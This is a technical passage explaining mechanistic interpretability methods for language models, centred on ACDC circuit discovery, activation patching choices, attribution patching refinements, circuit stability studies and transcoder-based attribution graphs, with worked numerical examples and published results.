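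Researchers next decide how finely to divide the model. The units can be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons, and researchers can also treat each token position separately. These units are the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one unit's output feeds into another's input.

Researchers then patch activations to find which nodes and edges they can remove without losing the behaviour. Whatever remains is the circuit. They often repeat the process with other prompts or a finer graph until they can explain what each part does. ACDC automates only the patching. A person still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the graph, and interpret the result.

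### What to put in place of an activation

To test whether an activation matters, an experimenter has to replace it with something. The simplest choice is zero, but later components may rely on the activation's usual value. Suppose a head writes 5 for one name and 7 for another, and a later component subtracts 6 from what it reads, leaving −1 or 1. If the experimenter replaces the head's output with zero, the later component is left with −6, which never happens in a normal run, so any damage that follows may have nothing to do with names.

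Mean ablation inserts the average over a set of prompts, here 6. This removes the information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. But the later component now gets 0, which also never occurs normally. An interchange intervention, or resample ablation, inserts the value from another prompt, so the component gets −1 or 1. Conmy and colleagues preferred this method because more interpretability projects had used it. They also cited Chan and co-workers' argument that zeros and averages push the model too far from activations that can occur.

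Averaging over many interchanges is different from mean ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation averages the activations, while repeated interchanges average their effects. If an activation is 1 or -1 equally often and the later component squares its input, every interchange gives 1, but mean ablation gives 0.

With interchange interventions, the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal components that deal with the landmark, and activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveal components that deal with the language. Neither swap reveals components that respond the same way to the original prompt and its replacement. In the Greater-Than task,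 Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to one ending in 01, so that nearly every ending became a valid answer.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. ACDC puts corrupted activations into a normal run ("noising"), which tests whether the behaviour depends on the originals. Putting normal activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose a component responds only if heads A and B both supply the right information. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough by itself, noising one changes nothing, but denoising one restores the behaviour.

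*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the replacement value, the metric and the reference prompts all still affect the results, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

### Two circuits that people found by hand

Hanna and colleagues traced the Greater-Than circuit backwards from the output. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects. MLPs cannot read information from earlier tokens, so they need attention heads to bring them the start year. Further patching identified a few heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the year's last two digits. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above the start year. The layer 11 MLP mostly raises those within about 50 years of it, while the layer 8 MLP affects the output mainly through the later MLPs.

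The researchers tested the circuit by giving its paths the normal prompt and everything else the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, not far below the full model's 81.7%. When they swapped the prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model needed the circuit for this task.

The other circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the earlier example, the model has to choose "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The classes work as follows:

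| Class of head | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect the second "John" and record where the first one was |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use this information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn later heads away from "John" |
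| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are missing |

On average, the full model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the lead was within 13% of that. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some sets of heads, the two leads then differed by up to 87% of the original lead. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour well but leaves out parts of the model that can also do the task.

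### A separate edge for every pair of components

In a transformer, each component's input from the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The graph therefore needs an edge from every component to every later one, including those many layers away, although transformer diagrams usually show each layer feeding only into the next.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that patching a node has the same effect as patching all the edges that leave it. Patching one edge directly changes the input to only one component, though the change then spreads to later components that read that component's output. If head A influences the model's output both directly and through head B, patching the edge from A to the model's output leaves the route through B intact.

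Conmy and colleagues usually gave each attention head separate query, key and value inputs, to distinguish edges that affect where the head attends from edges that affect what it copies. Represented this way, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,923 edges. Of these, 31,320 run into the heads' inputs, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The other 432 connect each head's three inputs to the head itself.

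The model's weights alone don't show which of these edges matter. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, explains that large effective weights can connect components that never usefully interact, because all the components share the same limited number of dimensions. Patching tests whether an edge matters on actual prompts.

### How ACDC prunes the graph

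ACDC needs a graph G, a set of normal prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold τ above zero. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores all the activations. It then starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the output node and choose one of the edges that run into it, beginning with those from the latest layers.
2. Replace what this edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges deleted earlier also carry their corrupted values, and all the others carry whatever the model now computes.
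3. Run the model and compare its predictions with those of the unedited model.
4. If the predictions have moved away from the original by less than τ since the last deletion, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back, until every edge has had its test.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token t the probability G(t) and the pruned one gives it H(t), the divergence is

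D(G‖H) = Σ G(t) log(G(t) / H(t))

summed over all possible next tokens and averaged over the prompts. It is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If H′ is the graph H without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it can remove whole branches. Once it has deleted every edge leaving a component, that component can no longer affect the output. Removing the component's incoming edges then doesn't change the divergence at all, so ACDC deletes them too.

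The following example uses invented numbers. A small model has an embedding, a head A, a later MLP B and an output. Five edges connect them, leaving out the direct edge from the embedding to the output. Each entry gives the divergence before and after ACDC corrupts the edge.

| Edge, in order of testing | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 to 0.90, keep | 0 to 0.90, keep |
| A → output | 0 to 0.12, keep | 0 to 0.12, delete |
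| A → B | 0 to 0.60, keep | 0.12 to 0.85, keep |
| Embedding → B | 0 to 0.03, delete | 0.12 to 0.16, delete |
| Embedding → A | 0.03 to 1.00, keep | 0.16 to 1.00, keep |

At the lower threshold, ACDC keeps four edges and finds that A affects the output both directly and through B. At the higher threshold, it keeps only the three edges that run from the embedding through A and B to the output, so it misses A's direct effect.

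In the second run, the final divergence of 0.16 is higher than τ because the threshold limits only the damage from each deletion, and many small losses can add up. The order of testing can also change the circuit, because every test depends on the deletions before it. In one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads within each layer in increasing numerical order.

Each test runs the model on all the prompts. For the IOI task, with 50 prompts and without separate query, key and value inputs, ACDC took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have about 1.6 million edges in the finer graph, 48 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each test would also take more computation.

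### Six tasks and two competing methods

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on six tasks. Earlier researchers had found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. For the two "tracr" tasks, the correct algorithm is known because tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer.

| Task | Model | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | A sentence that names John and Mary and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" | "John" |
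| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | Any number from 18 to 99 |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention only | Documentation for a Python function, up to the next variable | The variable's name |
| tracr-xproportion | Compiled | a, x, b, x | Share of x so far: 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 |
| tracr-reverse | Compiled | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" | "ley" |

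They compared ACDC with two methods that they adapted from research on pruning and probing. Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives every node a number between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together, under a penalty for keeping many nodes, and SP finally rounds each to 0 or 1. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates the effect of corrupting a component C from the gradient of the metric F,

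importance = |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C|

averaged over the prompts, where x is the normal prompt and x′ the corrupted one. It then keeps the k highest-scoring components. Both methods select nodes, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit.

For the five tasks with a reference circuit, Conmy et al. varied each method's threshold (or its equivalent) and recorded its true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. They plotted one rate against the other and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a method that can recover the reference circuit exactly. They joined the points pessimistically, assuming no improvement between one tested setting and the next.

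The table gives the AUC for edges with corrupted activations. The task metric for IOI and docstrings is the difference between two answers' scores. For Greater-Than it is the probability difference, and for the tracr tasks it is the squared error.

| Task | What the method optimised | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
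| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| tracr-xproportion | Task metric | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| tracr-reverse | Task metric | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence, ACDC did best on all three language tasks, even when the researchers scored nodes instead of edges, which is a fairer comparison for the other two methods. With the task metrics, it did best only on docstrings and came last on Greater-Than and IOI.

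An overall ranking of the three methods is hard to defend. The paper's main text gives average AUCs of 0.596 for ACDC, 0.692 for SP and 0.407 for HISP, but the detailed results do not reproduce these averages. With KL divergence for the language tasks and the task metric for the tracr tasks, the figures in the table average 0.717 for ACDC, 0.657 for SP and 0.709 for HISP.

A method can also have a high AUC and still include many wrong edges. Conmy and colleagues' version of the Greater-Than circuit has 262 edges, which leaves more than 32,600 outside it. A false-positive rate of 1% would add about 327 wrong edges, more than the circuit itself contains.

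### Sixty-eight edges for Greater-Than

In the paper's best-known result, ACDC was run on Greater-Than at a threshold of 0.01585 and kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. They connected components of all five types in that circuit, forming paths from an early MLP through middle-layer attention heads to the late MLPs.

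This is an impressive reduction with no false positives, but the 68 edges are only about a quarter of the 262 in the reference circuit. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes ACDC as having rediscovered complete circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. The run used probability difference, the metric for which ACDC's AUC on this task was only 0.461. A single threshold can thus give a circuit with no false positives even though the method does poorly across the full range of thresholds.

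ACDC has also contributed to a new finding about how GPT-2 small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Mathwin and co-workers divided the graph by token position and found that much of the relevant information passed through the word "is", which doesn't indicate gender. Attention patterns in ordinary runs supported this route. Someone who edited only the activations at the name might have missed it.

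### Heads that lower the right answer

On IOI, ACDC at a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all from the reference circuit. Together they were enough to perform the task, but they came from only three of the circuit's seven classes. The negative name movers were missing. They appeared when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.00398, but ACDC then kept 443 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. These may be errors or parts of the circuit that the earlier work missed.

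When ACDC's objective was instead to maximise the correct name's lead over the other name, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a lead of 3, and the negative heads reduce this lead by 1. Removing them raises the lead to 4, which counts as an improvement, so ACDC always deletes them. KL divergence increases if removing the heads makes the model more confident than the full model, but ACDC still deletes them if the increase is smaller than τ.

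These heads matter to someone editing the model. Suppose an experimenter strengthens a name mover because ACDC has identified it, and a negative head reads its output. The negative head may then cancel part of the change, and the circuit would not show the cause.

### When the reference circuit is wrong

An AUC measures agreement with people's earlier findings, which were incomplete. The docstring task shows how much this matters. Heimersheim and Janiak had identified eight important heads by hand and suggested which connections between them mattered, but they had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues tested these connections and compared them with several circuits from ACDC:

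| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Lead of the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with the task metric, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

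The full model scores the correct variable highest, but the reference circuit on average scores a wrong one higher. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the reference and makes the same error. Its 98-edge circuit reproduces the model's behaviour much better, but any edge that isn't in the reference counts as a false positive. For this task, the near-perfect AUC of 0.982 therefore shows that ACDC can recover the circuit earlier researchers proposed, but not that it can recover what the model does.

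The other references are better but also imperfect. The IOI reference, with 1,041 edges, gives the correct name a lead of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. Hanna and colleagues' Greater-Than circuit included all the early connections to the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues simplified the circuit by including only the connections from the early MLPs.

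Published circuits have since also become less useful as tests, because an AI agent that seems to discover one may be repeating what it learned in training, which ACDC cannot do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the IOI circuit from memory.

### Why the compiled models gave low scores

ACDC scored only 0.679 and 0.200 on the two tracr tasks when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, even though these tasks should have been the easiest because each model implements a known program. When it replaced activations with zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero.

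*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) traced the low scores to a mismatch between the reference circuits and the patching method. In the proportion task, one attention head uses only the positional information in the embedding. That information is the same at a given position in every prompt, so replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and ACDC deletes the edge from the embedding to the head. Replacing it with zero, called zero ablation, removes the information, so ACDC keeps the edge. The reference circuit included this edge and therefore suited only zero ablation.

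When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched interchange interventions, and adapted SP and HISP to work on edges, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Neither reference is wrong, because whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task. Conmy and colleagues had already met this problem. They report in an appendix that they randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs because ACDC otherwise missed components that depended only on position.

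Zero ablation gave worse results in trained models. With KL divergence as the metric, it lowered ACDC's AUC from 0.982 to 0.906 on docstrings, from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than and from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI. In the docstring run at τ = 0.067, it produced a circuit with 177 edges instead of 98 and a KL divergence five times as high. Conmy and colleagues therefore advised against zero ablation in general.

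### A test on scrambled networks

The induction task let Conmy and colleagues compare circuits without a reference circuit. They measured how closely each circuit reproduced the full model's prediction of the repeated token, and how many edges it needed. The model has 305 edges, and the prompts were 40 passages of 300 tokens in which a pair of tokens occurs twice. Among circuits with more than about 20 edges, those from ACDC did slightly better. One ACDC circuit contained the two induction heads and the previous token head that earlier researchers had identified.

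A flexible search might produce a subgraph with the right behaviour even if the model contained no such mechanism. To check for this, the researchers scrambled the attention weights, which destroys the model's ability but leaves simple statistics, such as the average size of the activations, much the same. They then ran each method on the scrambled network to search for a subgraph that imitated the original model. A method that succeeds is constructing a circuit rather than finding one, because the scrambled network no longer contains the mechanism.

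All three methods did much better on the trained network than on the scrambled one. SP and HISP with zero ablation still made some progress on the scrambled network, and SP with corrupted activations made a little. This is evidence that ACDC is less prone than SP or HISP to finding circuits that don't exist. But the evidence comes from a two-layer model without MLPs, and a larger network has many more possible subgraphs.

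### One of two sufficient routes

ACDC can miss a component that the model really uses if another can do the same job. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads each supply a value, x and y, and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

Each head supplies a 0 or a 1, and the result is 1 if at least one head supplies a 1. On the test prompt, both do. Corrupting the first head's edge therefore doesn't change the output, and ACDC deletes it. The second head is now the only source of a 1, so corrupting its edge changes the output and ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains only the head that ACDC tested second.

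SP also found only one of the two heads, along with some unnecessary nodes. HISP found neither head. When both values are 1, the ReLU's input, 1 − x − y, is −1. The ReLU is flat there, so the gradient is zero for both heads.

Backup heads that compensate for a missing component create a similar problem in trained models. If an experimenter edits a concept out of the only route in ACDC's circuit, the model may still use the route that ACDC deleted.

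### From a circuit to a selective edit

A circuit lets an experimenter intervene more precisely than on a whole layer. With the Greater-Than circuit, they could change only what the late MLPs receive from the heads that carry the start year. All other components that read directly from those heads would still receive the heads' usual output.

Conmy and colleagues did not test whether such edits have fewer side effects, and they did not measure unrelated concepts in the main experiments or the appendices. They computed KL divergence only on prompts for the task at hand. Because KL divergence covers every possible next token, it would register a shift from names towards other words on an IOI prompt, but it could not detect that the same edit made the model worse at French, or ruder, on other texts.

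Some parts of these circuits do more than one job. Hanna and colleagues found that the Greater-Than circuit also accounted for most of the model's performance on prompts about the price range of luxury goods. It was active even for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it caused the model to predict years that were too late. Changing the circuit to alter one of these completions would probably alter the others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) proposes that one of the induction heads in the small induction model also has a simpler function, repeating earlier tokens. In the docstring model, one head performs two functions at different token positions, which ACDC could not separate because its graph combined all positions.

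Even an edge that feeds a single component carries a whole vector. A head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions and an MLP to all 768, which leaves room for many features besides the one under study. If two prompts differ only in the start year, patching the edge from one to the other changes only what depends on the year. This makes the experiment precise but also means it cannot show what else the edge carries. Adding a steering vector to the same edge, or patching it from an unrelated prompt, could disturb all of that other information.

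The circuit also doesn't show how the model encodes the information. Hanna and colleagues knew which heads carried the start year, and the year appeared to have an orderly structure in those heads' outputs. But when they erased everything about the year that a linear probe could extract from those outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the model could still tell later years from earlier ones.

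## Later tests of circuit discovery and circuits built from features

A circuit can guide a selective edit only if the same connections matter on prompts other than those used to find it. Checking this requires extracting many circuits, which is slow with ACDC. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. To save time, many methods developed after ACDC estimate the effect of patching each edge instead of measuring it.

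### Estimating patches from a gradient

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy extended it to edges. It estimates the effect of a patch much as HISP does. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation, from a to its corrupted value a′, by the gradient of the metric M.

One backward pass gives this gradient for every edge, and one forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′. These three passes replace the tens of thousands needed to patch every edge of GPT-2 small separately.

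The estimate treats M as linear, so like HISP it can miss an important edge where M is flat. Suppose M = min(a, 1), and patching lowers a from 3 to 0. M falls from 1 to 0, but its gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs between the normal and the corrupted prompt. If a falls evenly, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the distance and 1 for the rest. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in a, −3, gives the correct change in M, −1.

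Averaging the gradients gives a poor estimate when a changes unevenly. Suppose a rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 2 and 0. EAP-IG weights the gradients equally and estimates that the output changes by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the change in a during its own step gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) introduce CEAP, a method based on this second calculation. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as patching, but EAP-IG may not.

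The highest-scoring edges also may not form a working circuit. ACDC tests each edge with earlier deletions in place, while attribution methods score all edges once and keep the highest-scoring ones. In Makou and colleagues' experiments on models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. But they also note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on a circuit-discovery benchmark, so the loss from approximation seems to depend on the task and the circuit size.

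### Circuits found on different prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They first measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With plain attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

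They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, using IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. To compare circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages:

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
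|---|---|---|
| Resample one data set with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Draw a new data set | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges, and at 0.799 they share about 89%. On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, although later papers cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. This comparison is not exact, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Resampling leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, which may be why it changed the circuits more than a new data set did.

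The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven variants of the method with the most typical circuit among them. On IOI the overlap fell as low as 0.07, but these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is poor evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour. Greater-Than is a better test because six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. One of the six was the typical circuit, and the other five had an overlap with it of only 0.09 to 0.57.

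### What prompt templates imply for steering

Better scoring removes some of this instability. Wu and colleagues drew subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were similarly faithful to the model.

Differences between templates proved harder to remove. The researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts written in various templates. The circuits formed two groups, with many edges shared within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. A circuit averaged over many templates may therefore combine routes that the model uses on different prompts.

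This makes it hard to predict what steering a circuit will do on an unfamiliar template. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt to make plural verbs more likely on another, but singular verbs became more likely instead. They doubt that anyone can find a circuit that controls a task in every phrasing, because the possible phrasings are endless. They suggest using the overlap between circuits for different templates to judge how far to trust an edit.

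They also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, since such models might be forced to reuse one circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount. More overlap between tasks could mean more side effects from editing the model, because an edit to one task's circuit would alter more of another's.

One kind of variation is less worrying. Wu and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the output on a normal prompt with the output on a corrupted one:

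faithfulness = change in the circuit's output / change in the full model's output.

A perfect circuit scores 1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a score 0.27 away from 1, while a larger circuit's score was about 80 away. The researchers found that such extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed.

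### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can have different edges and still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model saw five tokens followed by a target, then ten distracting tokens, then the first five tokens again, and had to repeat the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, based on how often they appeared in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models.

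Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, but their Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher. This is at most weak evidence that the model has special mechanisms for rare words. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges were common to all three runs within a band. The circuits still worked almost equally well on the data from one another's runs.

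The researchers tested the edges unique to one band by adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. They call the ratio of the second gain to the first transfer efficiency, and it was 97% in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. The unique edges had no effect on their own. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with the shared edges alone.

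The same tests could detect when mechanisms really differed. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Circuits for these two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated runs on one rule. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

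The level of detail at which a circuit is tested also affects how faithful it seems. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the discovery method rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the shared core, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit used to guide edits to individual connections needs to be tested with only the selected connections kept, because the others may account for most of the accuracy.

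These results do not directly contradict those of Wu and colleagues, because Makou and colleagues changed the words within a fixed template, while Wu and colleagues changed the template and mainly compared edges. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether the model uses different mechanisms for them. The near-zero overlap between template groups looks more like the result for two separate rules than the one for word frequency, but this is only suggestive because the studies used different discovery methods and circuit sizes.

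Circuits that share the same edges can still carry different signals. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and co-workers in which the same attention head kept its role in IOI but carried different signals for different templates. Makou and colleagues did not test for such differences, because their circuits treat each head or MLP as a single unit. Steering a shared head along one direction could therefore work on one template and fail on another.

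### A guarantee against changed prompts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to select edges that small changes to the data set cannot easily dislodge. They create 1,000 random subsets by deleting each prompt with probability p, then run a discovery method on every subset. The final circuit includes only edges selected in more than a share τ of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error. The guarantee covers up to

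r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

added, removed or substituted prompts, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. Each prompt appears in 40% of subsets, so changing one can lower an edge's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points. An edge selected in more than 95% of subsets therefore stays above 55%, which is still a majority. Two changed prompts could affect 64% of the subsets and remove that majority, so r is 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would raise r to 59, but the data set would have to be large enough for circuit discovery to work on the remaining 1%.

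In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified circuits matched the perfect accuracy of the ordinary ones on IOI, on a harder version of IOI, and on Greater-Than. They used 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges, respectively. On prompts from a different distribution, they used 40%, 2% and 80% fewer edges, with equal or better accuracy. Anani and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, so these gains may be somewhat larger than a user would get.

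The guarantee does not cover edges with intermediate selection rates, so new data could still add some of them to the circuit. It also does not cover a switch to a new template, which changes every prompt at once. An edge can also pass because the discovery method makes the same mistake on nearly every subset. Certification therefore works well for discarding edges that depend on a few prompts, but it cannot establish that the remaining edges are the right ones to edit.

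### Circuits made of features

A stable edge between two components still carries many features. Marks and co-workers addressed this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) by using the latents of sparse autoencoders as the nodes of the graph. They estimated each latent's effect with attribution patching and added separate nodes for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. In one application, they started with a classifier trained to predict people's professions on data in which profession and gender coincided. Removing the features that a person judged irrelevant, such as those for gender, improved the classifier's predictions on data without this coincidence. This shows how a circuit can help someone choose what to edit, though the test measured a classifier's predictions, not the text that a model writes.

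A sparse autoencoder splits up an activation but does not show how an MLP computes its output. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer n is

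ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ z₁ + D₂→ₙ z₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ zₙ

where zᵢ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer i, and the matrix Dᵢ→ₙ contains the directions along which they write to layer n.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a model built from features. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On Shi and colleagues' scale of claims, this is a direct test of functional substitution.

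To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back in as a constant. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The replacement then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

edge weight = strength of the earlier feature × fixed weight between the two.

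A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold is applied. The attribution graph runs from the input tokens through features to the possible next tokens. Its nodes are proposed units in which the model encodes information, and its edges estimate which later features use that information.

For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had parallel paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Someone trying to change only one concept would want this kind of selectivity. However, the exact wrong answers were hard to predict. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, which would have suggested 92.

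### The replacement score

The constants that Ameisen and colleagues add back appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node affects later features but has no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produced it. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. To calculate it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge weight, rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and follow all paths back from the output until they end at an input token or an error node.

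Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A and 20% from an error node, while A gets 75% from the input tokens and 25% from another error node. The score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The other 0.40 consists of 0.20 from the first error node and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 from the second.

The next table compares the cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer, both with 10 million features. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives credit for every explained input to an important node, even if the path later reaches an error.

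| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Shorter paths can account for most of the improvement. If each step preserves about 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps preserve 0.8^2.3, or about 60%. At 78% per step, 3.7 steps preserve about 40%. But shorter paths are not always more accurate. In one graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer version collapsed this process. If the original model works the same way, the simpler graph doesn't show part of its computation.

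The remaining 39% of the influence traces back to information the transcoder did not reconstruct. This figure is not the model's error rate, and it does not imply that the other 61% is a verified explanation. As with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, the missing information may include part of a target concept, which editing features would not change. In some cases, almost all the relevant information is missing. When someone requested malware in scrambled text, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

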